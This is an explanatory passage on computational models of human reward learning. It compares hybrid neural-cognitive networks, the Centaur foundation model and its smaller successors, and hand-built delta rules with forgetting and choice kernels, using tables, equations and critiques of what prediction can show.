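| RL-ANN | Its old value and the latest payoff, by a learned rule | 60.8% | 0.50 |
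| Context-ANN | The same, plus the current values of all four pictures | 65.4% | 0.42 |
| Memory-ANN | The latest payoff and a learned memory of earlier payoffs | 68.3% | 0.38 |
| Unconstrained RNN | No separate values; all inputs mix freely | 68.3% | 0.38 |

Eckstein and colleagues chose the size and training settings of each network separately, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why a model performed worse. They also simulated choices from each model and confirmed that the comparison could identify which model had produced them. More elaborate sequence models, including transformers, gave similar results to the unconstrained RNN.

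### Why a more flexible update gained almost nothing

RL-ANN replaces the equations in both modules. In the reward module, a network receives the chosen picture's old value and its payoff, and returns the new value:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(a) = W_2 \tanh\big(W_1\,[\,Q(a),\,r\,] + b_1\big) + b_2$$

Training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. The network could learn an update rule of almost any shape. For example, it could learn that payoffs above some level stop mattering, that a disappointment changes the value more than an equally large pleasant surprise, or even that a higher payoff lowers the value. Yet RL-ANN scored only 0.2 points higher than Best RL, and the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.12). When the researchers plotted the update RL-ANN had learned, the new value rose almost linearly with both the payoff and the old value, so the learned rule was close to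 the delta rule.

RL-ANN's failure to improve is the most informative result in the series. A researcher who tried new equations one at a time would not know when to stop, but fitting RL-ANN in effect tests a whole class of them at once. Since none helped, the 7.5-point gap between RL-ANN and the unconstrained network must come mostly from information that the classical layout discards. After each trial, that layout keeps only one value per picture and a record of the last choice, so it loses whether the last three payoffs were rising or falling, how high payoffs have been over the whole block, and the order in which the participant tried the pictures.

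Eckstein and colleagues conclude that no change to Best RL's update rules would improve prediction. Their experiment, which covers one task, supports this for rules that use the same inputs as Best RL and are identical for every participant. It doesn't rule out improvement from classical models with more memory.

### Adding context, then memory

Context-ANN tests whether people judge a payoff against the alternatives. Fifty points may affect a participant differently when she expects 10 from the other pictures than when she expects 90. The reward module therefore receives all four current values, and the action module receives its own previous outputs for all four pictures. The score rose to 65.4%, closing about three fifths of the gap between Best RL and the unconstrained network. As with the gambles, relaxing the assumption that options are independent helped far more than reshaping a curve.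 In the drift rule that Ji-An and colleagues found with tiny networks, one option's value also affects another's.

Context-ANN still has nowhere to store the past except in the values and perseveration terms that also drive choice. Memory-ANN gives each module a separate memory. In the reward module, this is a list of numbers, *s*, which the network updates from the latest payoff and its own previous state:

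$$s_{\text{new}} = \tanh\big(W_1\,[\,r,\,s\,] + b_1\big), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(a) = W_2\, s_{\text{new}} + b_2$$

The action module has a similar memory of past choices. With these additions, the hybrid matched the unconstrained network (*P* = 0.75 for the difference), even though it is still much more restricted. Its reward module never receives the identity of the chosen picture, its action module never receives the payoff, and the values of unchosen pictures can only fade at a fixed rate. Removing any of these restrictions did not improve the predictions. A different set of restrictions might do equally well, so the match does not show that the mind has exactly these two modules.

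The researchers also gave classical models one extra variable to remember, a learning rate that increases after surprising outcomes. These models did slightly better than Best RL but much worse than the network. A single hand-written variable of this kind does not capture what people retain from earlier trials.

Some of the gain from memory could come from a network's ability to identify types of participants. In *Excessive Flexibility?*, Katahira (2025) simulated 100 choosers who all followed the same classical rule, half with a learning rate of 0.1 and half with 0.9. He then fitted a recurrent network and the correct rule with a single shared learning rate, which came out between those two values. Within about 20 trials, the network had adapted to whichever kind of chooser it was predicting. For the choosers he plotted, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and true probabilities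 (0 is a perfect match) was about 0.05 for the shared rule and below 0.01 for the network. The network therefore predicted better even though the choosers' learning involved no mechanism that the rule lacked.

Best RL and RL-ANN also apply one rule to everybody, so part of Memory-ANN's improvement over them may reflect differences between people. Memory-ANN's design limits how large that part can be, because inferring someone's learning rate requires relating her choices to the payoffs before them, and neither module receives both. The modules could still pick up simpler traits, such as earning a lot or switching often. Eckstein and colleagues also found that the reward memory changes over a session along with the same participant's behaviour, though they say that fully separating the two effects needs more work.

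### Letting the models choose for themselves

In open-loop simulations, Eckstein and colleagues ran each fitted model on all 4,134 blocks with the same payoff schedules and compared its choices with the participants' choices.

They first looked at pairs of trials on which someone chose the same picture twice. Suppose the second payoff was 60 points and the first was either 40 or 80. A delta rule keeps a running average of payoffs. If it starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.3, the picture's value ends at about 51 after payoffs of 40 and 60, and at about 59 after 80 and 60. The rule therefore predicts that people are more likely to stay with the picture whose payoff has just fallen. People were instead more likely to stay when the payoff had risen, as if they expected the increase to continue. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN predicted this pattern, but Best RL and RL-ANN, which rely on the running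 average, predicted the opposite. This is strong evidence against the running average as an account of the participants' choices.

The other checks concerned the order of choices. People often chose the same picture many times and then cycled through all four in four consecutive trials, presumably to see whether another had become better. The researchers also ran the sequences through a standard compression program. In the last row of the table, a random sequence would score 1, and higher numbers mean more patterned choices.

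| Measure | People | RL-ANN | Context-ANN | Memory-ANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run on one picture | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of four-picture cycles | 5.37 | 2.68 | 3.87 | 4.62 |
| Compressibility | 1.73 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

Memory-ANN did not differ significantly from people in run length or compressibility. It was also the only one of the three hybrids to reproduce how the influence of past payoffs on people's choices faded over the preceding 20 trials. But it produced about 14% fewer cycles than people did (*P* < 0.001). The paper's main text states that the model captures the human preference for both runs and cycles, which is fair as a comparison with the other hybrids but omits this shortfall.

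The cycles make it harder to infer values from choices. A participant who tries all four pictures in turn chooses the third because she has just tried the first two, so her choice is weak evidence of how much she likes that picture. A model without a memory for sequences has to attribute such choices to option values or noise, whereas Memory-ANN can account for them through its action module without changing the option values.

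### What Q means in Memory-ANN

Memory-ANN has a value, Q, for each picture, as a classical model does, but its reward module computes Q without using the picture's previous value or a prediction error. Q rises with the payoff along an S-shaped curve, and the memory state determines the curve's position and steepness.

Suppose a participant receives 80 points three times in a row from one picture and then 30 points from the same picture. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.3, the delta rule gives that picture a value of about 58. If the three payoffs of 80 had come from a different picture, the picture that paid 30 would have a value of 44. Memory-ANN assigns it the same value in both cases, because its reward module receives only the sequence 80, 80, 80, 30, not which picture produced each payoff. Its memory averages past payoffs over both short and long periods, but across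 all the pictures together.

This may work partly because of the task. Each payoff varied around the picture's current average with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the averages drifted slowly, so a picture's last payoff typically predicted its next average to within about 5 points on a 100-point scale. There was little need to combine several payoffs from the same picture. In reversal learning, where the outcome is usually either a reward or nothing, a single outcome is a much less reliable guide to an option's value. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applies the same kind of hybrid to humans and other primates. It reports that the best predictions came from Context-ANN, which does use an option's old value to compute its new one. The study supports the general method and the importance of context, but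 it suggests that Memory-ANN's form of memory may not carry over to every task.

When Eckstein and colleagues gave the trained reward module the same payoff on every trial, it produced a smaller Q early in the block than later. When they first exposed the module to a long run of a different payoff, its response to the test payoff varied widely with that history, and the effect took up to several dozen trials to wear off. Such differences can change the predicted choice. If, for example, 70 points produced a Q of 1 early in a block and 2 later, while the other three pictures stayed at 0 and the action module added nothing, the probability of repeating the choice would be 48% early and 71% later, although the participant won the same number of points.

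One reading is that people's sensitivity to reward really changes. The largest source of variation in the memory state controlled the steepness of the curve, and Eckstein and colleagues interpret it as current reward sensitivity. It rose slightly after large rewards and fell slightly after small ones. When it was high, participants were especially likely to repeat a choice that had earned a large reward and especially unlikely to repeat one that had earned a small reward. They also responded faster (*z* = −13.3), although the model's training data did not include response times. The researchers measured these effects relative to each participant's average within a block, so the effects are not just differences between quick, attentive people and slow, distracted ones. On this reading, Q still measures how much a reward is worth to the participant, and that worth varies from moment to moment.

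On the other reading, Q steers choice but no longer measures worth. Early in a block, a participant has good reason to try the other pictures, however much she likes winning 70 points. Memory-ANN can represent this exploration by giving the same payoff a lower Q early on, and Eckstein and colleagues link the rise in Q over the block to a shift from exploring to exploiting. A similar problem arises if she simply starts to choose more consistently. The hybrids have no inverse temperature, so their Q is in log-odds, and a fitted model can represent this consistency as greater sensitivity to points.

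The response times confirm that the memory state tracks something real in the participants, but they are consistent with both interpretations. Participants may respond faster because they care more about points or because they have settled on a picture and keep pressing the same key.

The second reading is safer because it covers only what the model was trained to capture, which is how the history of payoffs affects the next choice. Work with other kinds of model has also cast doubt on Q as a learned estimate of reward. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants in a different kind of learning task. A fast working-memory process combined with a slower, habit-like one explained their learning best, and she argues that neither process is a standard RL computation of value.

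Memory-ANN is still more useful than an unconstrained network for studying values, because it separates the influence of past payoffs on a choice from that of past choices and shows when the influence of payoffs grows or shrinks. To test whether that influence tracks what a payoff is worth to participants, a researcher would need to measure worth separately at several points in a block, such as through ratings of a payoff or offers to trade points for something else. The procedure Eckstein and colleagues describe includes no such measure.

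## The case for foundation models trained on many experiments

Each tiny network or hybrid model describes one task. If a laboratory adds a fifth picture to its bandit, or asks the same people to choose between gambles instead, it has to fit a new model, often to thousands of new choices. The parts of the new model may not correspond to those of the old one. A foundation model of choice covers many tasks with a single set of weights. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in July 2025. His co-authors included Eckstein, Ji-An, Mattar and Peterson, so some of the same people have worked on several of these approaches.

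### Turning experiments into text

Centaur was trained on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes how the researchers rewrote each experiment in English by hand, with one transcript for each participant's whole session. They chose experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be put into words with little loss. The collection therefore leans towards learning and decision-making and leaves out tasks that text can't convey.

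A transcript of a four-armed bandit starts with short instructions, which name the four keys and tell the participant to win as many points as she can. One line follows for each trial. With invented payoffs and the key presses in bold, part of it looks like this:

> You press **G** and get 62 points.
>
> You press **G** and get 57 points.
>
> You press **O** and get 41 points.
>
> You press

If the model gives G a probability of 0.5 at this point and the participant did press G, the loss is the usual NLL, 0.69. Training counts the loss only at the key presses, so a wrong guess about "57" does not add to it. That number comes from the experimenter's payoff schedule, not from the participant. The model therefore learns to use payoffs only to the extent that they help it predict the next key.

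The researchers did not train a language model from scratch. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on general text, and froze its weights. To each layer they added a small correction called a low-rank adapter:

$$Y = XW + \alpha\,X L_1 L_2$$

Here *X* is the input to the layer, *W* holds the frozen weights, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are two narrow matrices that training adjusts. The α scales the correction and is unrelated to the learning rate for rewards. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, *W* would contain a million numbers. At rank 8, the setting used for Centaur, *L*₁ and *L*₂ would contain 8,000 each. Across the whole model, the adapters add 0.15% to Llama's parameters, or roughly 100 million. A single pass through the data took about five days on one graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

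Most of Centaur's abilities, such as reading instructions and keeping track of numbers in a long text, thus come from Llama. Even before fine-tuning, Llama's average NLL on Psych-101 was 0.58, close to the 0.56 of the models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. Llama could have memorised published data, but a contamination test in Binz, Akata and colleagues' preprint *Centaur* (2024) found no evidence of this.

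### Held-out participants

The main test withheld a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's average NLL on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the task-specific models. The table shows the preprint's scores for the individual tasks that involve learning from reward, rounded to two decimals.

| Task | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
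| Drifting four-armed bandit | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Changing bandit | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Iowa Gambling Task | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Two-stage task | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Probabilistic instrumental learning | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Horizon task | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

On the four-armed bandit, Centaur assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 50%, compared with 40% for the classical model and 25% for guessing. The two models performed almost equally on probabilistic instrumental learning, and the classical model did better on the horizon task, a two-armed bandit that varies how many choices remain. The preprint's text mentions only one task on which Centaur did worse, but its table shows two, the other being a grammar judgement task (1.44 against 1.41).

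The classical model in most of these rows is a delta rule with six parameters. It has separate learning rates for outcomes above and below expectation, a bonus for repeating the last choice, and a term for how often the participant has chosen each option. The rule is reasonable but not the best available. For example, its values for unchosen options never fade, whereas the best classical model that Eckstein and colleagues found for a similar task includes forgetting. A stronger rule might have narrowed the gap on the drifting bandit.

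Binz and colleagues also fitted the classical models with one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur uses all of a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Katahira's simulations showed that this gives a flexible model an advantage even when the simple rule describes each individual correctly. One analysis in the preprint suggests how large that advantage can be. On two tasks without feedback learning, choices between gambles and choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, Centaur predicted better than the estimated noise ceiling. This is possible because the usual estimate treats each answer as independent of the person's other answers. If half of all people always took the early payment and half always waited, nobody could predict a stranger's first answer with an NLL below 0.69, but after a few answers the rest would be almost certain. When the researchers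 gave Centaur each question on its own, it only matched the task-specific models. On those two tasks, Centaur therefore did better because it used each person's earlier answers, and it was no more accurate than the classical models in describing how people weigh a single pair of options.

Two further results concern data that Centaur was not trained on. People tend to respond more slowly when they are torn between options, so the researchers used the uncertainty of each model's predictions to estimate nearly four million response times. Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the classical models and 75% for Llama. The researchers also used an earlier study's brain scans of 94 people doing the two-stage task, and found that Centaur's internal activations predicted the recorded activity better than Llama's. In the preprint, the fit was best in the left motor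 cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the keys. The researchers acknowledge that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this result, so it is weak evidence that the model processes rewards as a brain does.

### When Centaur makes its own choices

The researchers also ran open-loop simulations on three tasks. On the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 versus 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the two-stage task, some simulated runs showed purely model-free learning, some purely model-based learning and others a mixture, as in a human sample. This suggests that Centaur does not just reproduce an average participant.

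The third simulation produced the figure that news reports quote most often. In the original study, participants predicted moves made in four economic games by other people and by an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur, put in the participants' place, was right about the people 64% of the time and about the agent 35% of the time. The human participants had also predicted people better than the agent. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported this as "up to 64% accuracy" across a series of psychological experiments. But the figure comes from one study of games and does not measure how often Centaur predicts a choice correctly in a bandit task.

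### New stories, new options and new domains

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports tests on new experiments that differ increasingly from the training data. Psych-101 includes the two-stage task with a story about spaceships travelling to planets in search of treasure. When the story was changed to one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 (lower is better), Llama 0.63 and a classical mixture of model-based and model-free learning 0.61. The next test added a third option to the horizon task, which usually has two. Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the classical model 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 for random guessing.

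The 0.98 comes from a classical model whose parameters the researchers took from the most similar training experiment and did not refit, so that no model was fitted to the new task. The result shows that parameters estimated on one version of a task can transfer very poorly to another, which should worry anyone who treats a fitted learning rate or exploration bonus as a lasting trait of people. It doesn't show that a delta rule describes three-option choices badly, because a laboratory would normally refit the rule.

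Logical reasoning was the domain furthest from the training data, since the researchers had deliberately excluded it from Psych-101. Fine-tuning still improved the NLL from 1.92 to 1.65. The comparison included no classical model because no training task was similar enough to take parameters from.

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants, almost 26 million responses and a wider range of ages and nationalities. They compared models using Cohen's *d*, the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores. Companies usually turn a language model into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions or reason step by step. This training made the models slightly worse at predicting people's responses (average *d* of 0.11 for instruction-following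 and 0.14 for reasoning). Fine-tuning on human choices instead improved Centaur's predictions on Psych-201 tasks outside its training set, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The gain is therefore specific to training on human behaviour, and some of it carries over to new experiments.

### How large the model has to be

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, which makes it too large for the equipment of many psychology departments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) investigated whether it needs that many. They fine-tuned fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, using the same transcripts and held-out participants, and compared them with their own reproduction of Centaur. Their numbers are higher than the 0.44 reported in *Nature* because they averaged over tasks rather than responses.

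Model size made little difference on held-out participants. Fine-tuning improved the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 0.731 to 0.528, and the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter version was only 0.019 better. The reproduced Centaur scored 0.524. The model size needed to match it depended on the rank of the adapters, which determines how much fine-tuning can change the model. Matching it took 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8, and 0.6 billion at rank 32 or above. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.520 at rank 64. These small models had an advantage because the reproduced Centaur used rank 8 and stored its frozen weights at lower precision. The result shows that a small model can reach Centaur's accuracy, but it does not rule out that a 70-billion-parameter model with the same adapters would do better.

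The models differed more on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that they had never encountered. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly scored between 0.788 and 1.033 on these experiments, but had differed by only 0.028 on Psych-101. A tenfold increase in size improved the score by 0.104 in the Qwen family and 0.172 in the Llama family, compared with 0.014 and 0.026 on Psych-101. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models did better on the new experiments than a 14-billion-parameter model without any fine-tuning. Small models seem to learn the trained tasks about as well as large ones, but what they learn transfers less to new experiments.

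### A noise ceiling for small studies

Oh and Gobet recommend using small foundation models to estimate the noise ceiling. Ger and colleagues had used a recurrent network for this, but such a network needs a lot of data from the task being studied, and most human studies don't collect enough. A small foundation model has already learned from tens of thousands of people. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 people on a two-armed bandit, and its delta rule has a loss of 0.50 per trial while the foundation model has a loss of 0.35. At least 0.15 per trial is then predictable structure that the rule doesn't capture. If the foundation model's loss were 0.49 instead, the laboratory would have little reason, on that evidence, to add new mechanisms to the rule.

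The main evidence for treating such scores as a ceiling is that models of different sizes and families reached nearly the same score, and each doubling of the training data helped less than the last (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 for the largest Qwen model). But all the models shared the same transcripts, training objective and type of adapter, so they may have converged on the limit of the method, a possibility Oh and Gobet acknowledge. The horizon task is also a direct counterexample. The delta rule scored 0.36 on it, better than Centaur's 0.40, so people were more predictable than Centaur's score implied. Like a recurrent network's score, a foundation model's score is only a lower bound on how predictable people are, and a laboratory should use the best score from any model as its estimate.

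If a small model badly predicts a task unlike those in Psych-101, the behaviour will look noisier than it is, and a mediocre hand-written rule may seem to capture everything predictable about it. Oh and Gobet therefore call the model's estimates of how predictable behaviour is trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 but unvalidated for others. Even a good score is useful only if the model achieves it by using what the participant saw and earned. Some critics dispute that it does, and Oh and Gobet tested this by removing parts of the transcripts.

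### Following one person across tasks

Psych-101 doesn't link participants across experiments, so Centaur could not learn whether a person who explores a lot in a bandit task also takes risks with gambles. Binz and colleagues gave language models a written description of each participant, with age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available, but predictions hardly changed (*d* between −0.02 and 0.02).

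In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) used people's choices instead. They recruited 601 people, each of whom did six of twelve tasks from two of four categories: bandits, trade-offs such as risk and delay, structure learning, and social decisions. Cross-Centaur receives a person's transcript from one task and a description of another, and predicts their choices in the second. They built it from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they first fine-tuned on Psych-101. They call this intermediate model Centaur, but it is much smaller than the original Centaur.

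Cross-Centaur predicted held-out participants better than the intermediate model did, but its training had also included these tasks. Replacing a participant's transcript with another person's is a better test of whether the model uses information about the individual.

| Task to predict | Own transcript | Stranger's transcript | No transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
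| Trade-offs | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Structure learning | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Social decisions | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

A person's own transcript always helped more than a stranger's. The difference was 0.068 for trade-offs and 0.054 for social decisions, where choices depend heavily on preferences, but only 0.024 for bandits. This may be because a player's choices in the bandit soon reveal her habits, so a transcript from another task adds less.

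When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the cross-task training, Cross-Centaur still beat the intermediate model on nine of the twelve tasks, but by less than 0.01 on seven of them. They also trained simple classifiers to detect tendencies such as risk-seeking from the models' internal activations. When the behaviour came from a different category of task, the classifiers worked better with Cross-Centaur than with the intermediate model for three categories and slightly worse for social decisions.

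This is a promising way to use a foundation model to infer what people value, because a preference that matters in one situation should show up in others too. So far, however, the evidence only covers how people tend to choose. The risk-seeking score summarises a person's choices in a card game, and she could score highly because she enjoys gambling or because she misjudges the odds.

### Predicting people and playing well

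A model that earns many points in a task may still be poor at predicting how people play it. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, measured both abilities on the same tasks. The benchmark covers 24 cognitive experiments and focuses on models that return a single choice from a list without writing out their reasoning. One of the seven open models tested was Minitaur, an 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur that Binz and colleagues released for laboratories with ordinary hardware.

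In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants sort cards by a rule they must discover from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Of the seven models, Nox, which was trained for structured decisions, chose correctly most often when it did the task itself (32.1% of trials). But its negative log-likelihood (NLL) for predicting people's choices was 1.552, worse than the 1.386 of uniform guessing. Minitaur predicted people's choices best, with an NLL of 1.344, but chose correctly on only 28.2% of trials when it did the task itself.

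Part of this reversal depends on how the researcher turns probabilities into actions. When Hou had every model take its most probable option, Minitaur, already the best predictor of the seven, also became the best player, with 34.3% correct. Its lead in prediction meant little, though, because a reference model specific to the task scored 0.840. Card sorting is not among the Psych-101 tasks in the Centaur preprint's results, so Minitaur's weak score fits Oh and Gobet's finding that small models transfer poorly.

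On the horizon task, which Minitaur had been trained on, models that earned more generally also predicted people better. Nox earned the most and predicted people better (0.408, where lower is better) than every model except a delta rule fitted to just 25 people, which scored 0.400 but earned less than Nox. Minitaur scored 0.409. In the preprint, the same kind of rule had also beaten the full-size Centaur on this task. All the models Hou examined on this task adjusted less than people did when more choices remained. The experimenters designed the task to measure this adjustment, so a model can have a good average score and still miss much of the effect they were studying.

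### Prediction without a mechanism

Even if Centaur predicted choices perfectly, a more basic objection would remain. *Centaur: A model without a theory* states it this way: "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation." A delta rule makes a claim about how choices come about, and that claim has consequences in situations nobody has yet observed. If a drug halves the learning rate, the rule predicts how much more slowly people will recover after the best option changes. Centaur has no learning rate to halve. Researchers could train it on thousands of choices from people on the drug, and it might then predict such people's choices very well, but the researchers would know no more than before about what the drug does.

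The critique adds that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of a human mind and that nobody has severely tested it on the particular effects that distinguish one psychological theory from another. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found it could recall far too many digits and respond far too fast. In tests by the group of one critic, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, where people typically manage about seven, and could respond in one millisecond when prompted to (ArnoldIT, *The human mind in software it is alive*, 2025). Bowers compares it to a digital clock that agrees with an analogue one but works quite differently inside.

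The digit result is the more informative of the two. People fail at long lists because their memory is limited. A language model has the whole list in its input and can copy it, so any human-like failures must come from imitating errors in its training data, and there are no errors to imitate on lists much longer than people attempt. Centaur had predicted held-out people's recall much better than the task-specific model (0.55 against 0.94), but this failure could not have been foreseen from that result. The reaction times bear less directly on the claims of Binz and colleagues, who estimated response times from the uncertainty of Centaur's predictions and not from the times it gives when prompted.

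*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* already answers part of this objection. It says that a model that predicts behaviour in any domain is a step towards a unified theory, and leaves translating the model into a theory for future work. In the meantime, researchers could use Centaur to try out experimental designs before recruiting participants, study its internal activations for hypotheses about people, or look for choices that it predicts and a hand-written model doesn't. A case study in the paper used the last method to improve a simple rule for choosing between products. The preprint made a stronger claim, that Centaur met most of the psychologist Allen Newell's criteria for a theory of cognition, including that the model could be realised within a brain.

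The objection is convincing against the preprint's claim, and researchers who build such models partly agree with it. Oh and Gobet write that their own models commit to no mechanism and don't explain how a choice is generated. The objection is much weaker against using Centaur as a tool. Centaur can serve as a benchmark for which choices are predictable without producing them the way people do, provided that it stays close to the tasks it was trained on. But the explanation then has to come from another model. Centaur contains no number for what ten points are worth to a participant, so a researcher who wants to estimate that still has to write an equation for how the value of points affects choice, and can use Centaur only to find where the equation goes wrong.

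## The case for hand-built learning rules

Researchers who write learning rules by hand usually want to do more than predict the next choice. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, describe four common uses of models. Researchers simulate choices to find out what a theory implies, estimate parameters to describe a person or the effect of a drug, compare models to decide between mechanisms, and compute quantities they cannot observe directly, such as option values. Neural networks and foundation models do best when models are compared on how well they predict choices. To estimate parameters and option values, researchers need to know what each number in the model stands for, and in a classical RL model they decide this before fitting.

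Giving each parameter a fixed role also makes some failures easy to spot. A negative learning rate may improve a model's fit, but it makes no sense as learning because every outcome would push the option's value away from that outcome. Wilson and Collins treat such an estimate as a sign that the model lacks something important. Nobody can check the individual weights of a large network in this way.

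### Forgetting and perseveration as equations

Researchers extend the delta rule one term at a time. The basic rule changes only the value of the chosen option. Forgetting adds an update for each unchosen option *b*, which moves its value towards a default μ at a rate φ between 0 and 1:

$$Q(b) \leftarrow Q(b) + \phi\,(\mu - Q(b))$$

*Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* uses this equation with μ = 0.5. Other researchers set μ to 0, so the value of an unchosen option decays to zero. One of Ji-An and colleagues' benchmark models works this way, as does the rule in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a study in which mice were rewarded with stimulation of dopamine neurons.

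The default can change predicted choices considerably. Suppose a participant ignores an option with a value of 0.8 for five trials, while the option she keeps choosing stays at 0.5. With φ = 0.2 and β = 4, the probability that she returns to the neglected option on the next trial is 60% if the default μ is 0.5 and 28% if it is 0. Without forgetting, it would be 77%.

For perseveration, many models keep a second number for each option, which Wilson and Collins call a choice kernel (CK). It follows the delta rule, but with the participant's choices in place of the outcomes:

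$$CK(a) \leftarrow CK(a) + \alpha_c\,(1 - CK(a)), \qquad CK(b) \leftarrow CK(b) + \alpha_c\,(0 - CK(b))$$

Here *a* is again the chosen option and *b* any other. The softmax function then combines value and habit:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(a) + \beta_c\,CK(a)\big)$$

If α_c is 0.3 and both kernels start at 0, three left choices in a row raise the left kernel to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66. With β_c = 1, the probability of another left choice is then 66% when the two options have equal values. Because the equation has separate terms for value and past choices, a researcher can calculate how much each contributes to a prediction.

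Readers can inspect the coding of outcomes just as easily. The mouse study counted a trial as rewarded if the animal received the cue for stimulation, even if it never collected the stimulation. A reader who doubts that the cue alone is worth as much as the stimulation can change one line of code and refit the model. *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, a study of rats, estimated from the animals' choices how strongly reward and non-reward each affected an option's value. Such a model cannot also estimate β, because changes in the two strengths can offset a change in β.

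### Testing a rule on simulated choosers

Before interpreting a fitted learning rate, a researcher should check whether the experiment can measure it. In a parameter recovery test, she simulates choosers with known parameters, fits the model to their choices and compares the estimates with the true values. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 choosers who followed the delta rule, each making 1,000 choices between a machine that paid out with a probability of 0.2 and one that paid out with a probability of 0.8. The estimates were close to the true parameters when β was between 1 and 10, and less accurate outside that range. When β is high, its exact size has little effect on choices. If the two machines' learned values stay 0.6 apart, a chooser with β = 10 picks the worse machine two or three times in a thousand trials, and one with β = 20 almost never does.

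A much shorter experiment can be enough to fit a hand-built model. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports a test with 200 simulated choosers, each completing four blocks of 50 trials. The fit recovered all seven parameters well. It estimated population and individual parameters together, so each chooser's estimates could also draw on data from the rest of the group. Tiny networks fitted without this pooling needed at least 500 trials per subject.

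Simulation can also show the effect of leaving a term out of a rule. Wilson and Collins simulated choosers who learned by the delta rule but also favoured one side. A model without a side bias recovered the learning rate and β poorly, and adding the bias greatly improved both estimates. This is a strong reason for anyone who wants to recover option values to model such habits, even if the habits themselves are of no interest.

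A related check, model recovery, tests whether a comparison between models selects the one that produced the data. Wilson and Collins simulated five rules, from random button-pressing to a delta rule with a choice kernel, and selected the best model with a score that penalises each extra parameter. When choices were noisy, the comparison identified the most complex rule in only 30% of the simulations that used it. But when the comparison did select that rule, there was a 97% chance that the rule had generated the data, assuming all five were equally likely beforehand. A simple rule can therefore win because noise hides the effects of the extra terms, and a laboratory that later compares the winner with a neural network may be using too weak a rule.

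Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery is a best case, because the simulated choosers follow the model and people probably don't. They therefore also recommend checking the fitted model in open-loop simulation. In one of their examples, a simulated RL agent learns from rewards in a reversal task. A model that only repeats past choices predicted the agent's choices better than one that stays after a reward and switches after a failure. But the repeating model ignores rewards, so it could never reverse its preference when the better option changed.

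### Option values and brain signals

To look for signs of option values in the brain, researchers run the fitted model on a participant's choices, record its values and prediction errors on each trial, and use regression to test whether a physiological signal correlates with them. *cpm*, a recent toolbox for computational psychiatry, supports this step. Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with brain scans, but they used all its internal activations together, so a good match does not show which quantity the brain signal correlates with.

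The method depends on an accurate learning rule. If people forget unchosen options but the rule keeps their values unchanged, its values will be wrong on many trials. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* includes simulations of this error. A correlation also cannot distinguish between two models whose values rise and fall together. It can support the claim that the brain tracks something like Q, but not the claim that Q measures how much the participant wants the outcome.

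### What can widen the gap between a rule and a network

A network may predict better than a hand-built rule because people's learning has structure that the rule lacks. But how much better it predicts also depends on how researchers set up the comparison.

The easiest way to give a neural network a large lead over a hand-built learning rule is to choose a weak rule. Wilson and Collins write that "competing models should not be strawmen" and ask researchers to put as much effort into fitting the alternatives as into their favourite. Dezfouli and colleagues attribute part of their network's success to its ability to track a long history of choices and rewards. Forgetting and a choice kernel capture some of that history with one or two parameters each, so researchers who compare the network with a plain delta rule credit it with finding effects that modellers have known about for years.

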